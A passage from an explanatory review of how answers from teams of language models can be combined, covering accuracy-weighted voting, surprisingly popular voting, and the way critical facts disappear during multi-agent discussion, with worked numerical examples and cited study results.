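Scoring added 7 to 9 points and the prompt added 2 to 3. The teams were very unequal, combining the old Qwen1.5-7B with either Qwen2.5-72B or DeepSeek-V3. Cui and colleagues compared only versions of debate, so it is unclear whether their method beats the stronger model alone or a vote on the first answers. Most teams had four members, so some of the gain may come from breaking two-two ties, which the vote settles at random.

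### Weighting votes by accuracy

Another approach gives more weight to the votes of more accurate models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) derive the best weights for models whose errors are independent. On a question with two options, a model with accuracy *p* should get the weight ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds of being right.

Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and two weak ones are each right 70% of the time. The strong model's weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and each weak model's is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Even when the weak models agree, their combined weight is only 1.69, so the strong model's answer always wins. To outvote it, the two weak models would each need to be right more than 75% of the time, which is also the accuracy they need to be worth adding to a plain vote. Three weak models at 70% could outvote it if they all agreed,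 because their combined weight would be 2.54.

With one weaker and one stronger model, this rule always selects the stronger model's answer, however small the gap between them, so the right answer is never selected when only the weaker model has it.

With more answer options, agreement between weak models is stronger evidence, because two models that err independently seldom pick the same wrong option. For *K* options the weight becomes ln((*K* − 1)*p* / (1 − *p*)). With four options, the strong model has a weight of 3.30 and the two weak models have a combined weight of 3.89, so when the weak models agree, their answer is chosen over the strong model's, with odds of 1.8 to 1 in its favour.

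But real models often pick the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues found that two models do so in an average of 60% of the cases where both are wrong. If the two weak models agree at that rate, their shared answer is only about as likely to be right as the strong model's. If they also tend to miss the same questions, the strong model's answer is more likely to be right.

Ai and colleagues estimated the models' accuracy without an answer key, from how often the models agreed. In a team of four that included GPT-4o, using these estimates to weight the votes beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three tests. Weighting also beat the best single model by about half a point on two of the tests, but scored 0.7 points below it on the third, MMLU.

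A weaker model's answer can win if the rule also takes into account how sure each model is. Suppose the strong model, with a weight of 2.20, gives the answer 8 a probability of 55% and the answer 10 a probability of 45%, while one weak model, with a weight of 0.85, gives 10 a probability of 95% and 8 a probability of 5%. Multiplying each probability by the model's weight and adding the results for each answer gives about 1.8 for 10 and 1.25 for 8, so the weak model's answer wins.

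In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that combines models' probabilities for each option and weights the models by estimated reliability. They used nine small models and 1,560 questions. They took the probabilities from the models' internal scores or from repeated answers, rather than from stated confidence, and estimated reliability without an answer key. Using the probabilities added 8.4 percentage points to the accuracy of a plain majority vote, and weighting the models added another 5.5. The final accuracy of 76.9% was 2.0 points above that of the best single model, or 1.6 points when that model also answered the mathematics problems eight times.

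The best weight for a much weaker model may be small. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) reports that a pair of models with a wide gap in accuracy gained only when one member, presumably the weaker, had between a twelfth and a sixth of the total weight. A weaker model with a sixth of the weight can change the result only when the stronger model favours its own first choice over the weaker model's answer by less than 20 percentage points.

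These studies all combined independent answers. After a discussion, models may agree only because one copied another, and the same weights would then count their agreement too heavily.

### Answers more popular than expected

In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed "surprisingly popular" voting, designed for people who share a misconception. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The winner is the answer whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share.

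Suppose seven of ten people answer 8 to the venue problem and expect 90% of the group to agree. The other three notice the cost of the food and answer 10, but they expect 70% of the group to miss it and answer 8. On average, the group predicts that 84% will answer 8 and 16% will answer 10. Since 30% actually answer 10, more than predicted, 10 wins. The method works because people who see through a common mistake can often predict that others will make it.

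Surprisingly popular voting provably finds the truth even when the experts are a minority (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021, *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*). However, the guarantee requires many voters (*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, 2021), and teams of models are usually small.

For models, Ai and colleagues conclude that the method is worse than a plain majority vote. In a simulation of four voters with accuracies from 60% to 90% and two options, it scored 79.9%, the majority vote 85.1% and the best voter 90.3%. But the simulated voters erred independently, so they had no shared misconception for the method to correct. Ai and colleagues also calculated the predictions from how often models' answers coincide, instead of asking the models for them. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a weaker model that sees the right answer could predict a stronger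 one's mistake.

The paper's own variant, inverse surprising popularity, does the reverse. With two options, it gives extra credit to answers from models that usually agree with the others. Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random. If both guessers give the wrong answer, the vote is tied, but the variant picks the right answer because the two reliable models always agree. On three real tests, it beat the majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 points. It is unlikely to help a weaker model that dissents, because such a model usually agrees with the others less often.

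### Keeping the dissent on record

A system can also report the dissenting answer and its reasons alongside the chosen one. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much information disappears during a discussion in *The Deliberative Illusion*. They split the background to 710 ethical dilemmas and 1,044 news issues into separate facts and marked those that could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position.

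After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the critical facts no longer appeared in any agent's response. For GPT-4.1 on news issues, 68% of the facts disappeared when the agents discussed the issues, compared with 19% when they did not interact. GPT-5 judged that the remaining facts gave a misleading picture in 65% of the ethical cases and 58% of the news cases.

Wan and colleagues also tested clear-cut moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. Discussion led to the wrong judgement in 19.2% of them. Lost facts may not explain all of these errors, because the single model might have misjudged some of the cases on a second attempt, even with all the facts.

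Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. Mixing models also made little difference to how many facts survived. On news issues, a team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts, while teams using only one of these models kept 32%, 65% and 72% respectively, an average of 56%.

The facts disappear from the agents' latest responses but remain in earlier ones, so a system could easily keep them. Wan and colleagues propose shared ledgers of evidence, explicit tracking of caveats, memory for individual facts, and checks before the agents reach consensus. They tested none of these, so it is not known whether a person or a judging model would decide better with such a record.

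A useful record would include each member's first answer and reasons, because disagreement at the end of a discussion can be a poor sign that the majority is wrong. On WinoGrande, where every question has two options, the figures in *Minority Sentinel* imply that the majority was right about as often when the debate ended in a split (86%) as when it ended in agreement (84%).

A ledger of the agents' claims could also preserve false ones. When Wan and colleagues gave one agent misinformation to defend, the misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs in fully connected discussions. Each entry would therefore need to show which agent made the claim and whether anything outside the discussion supports it.
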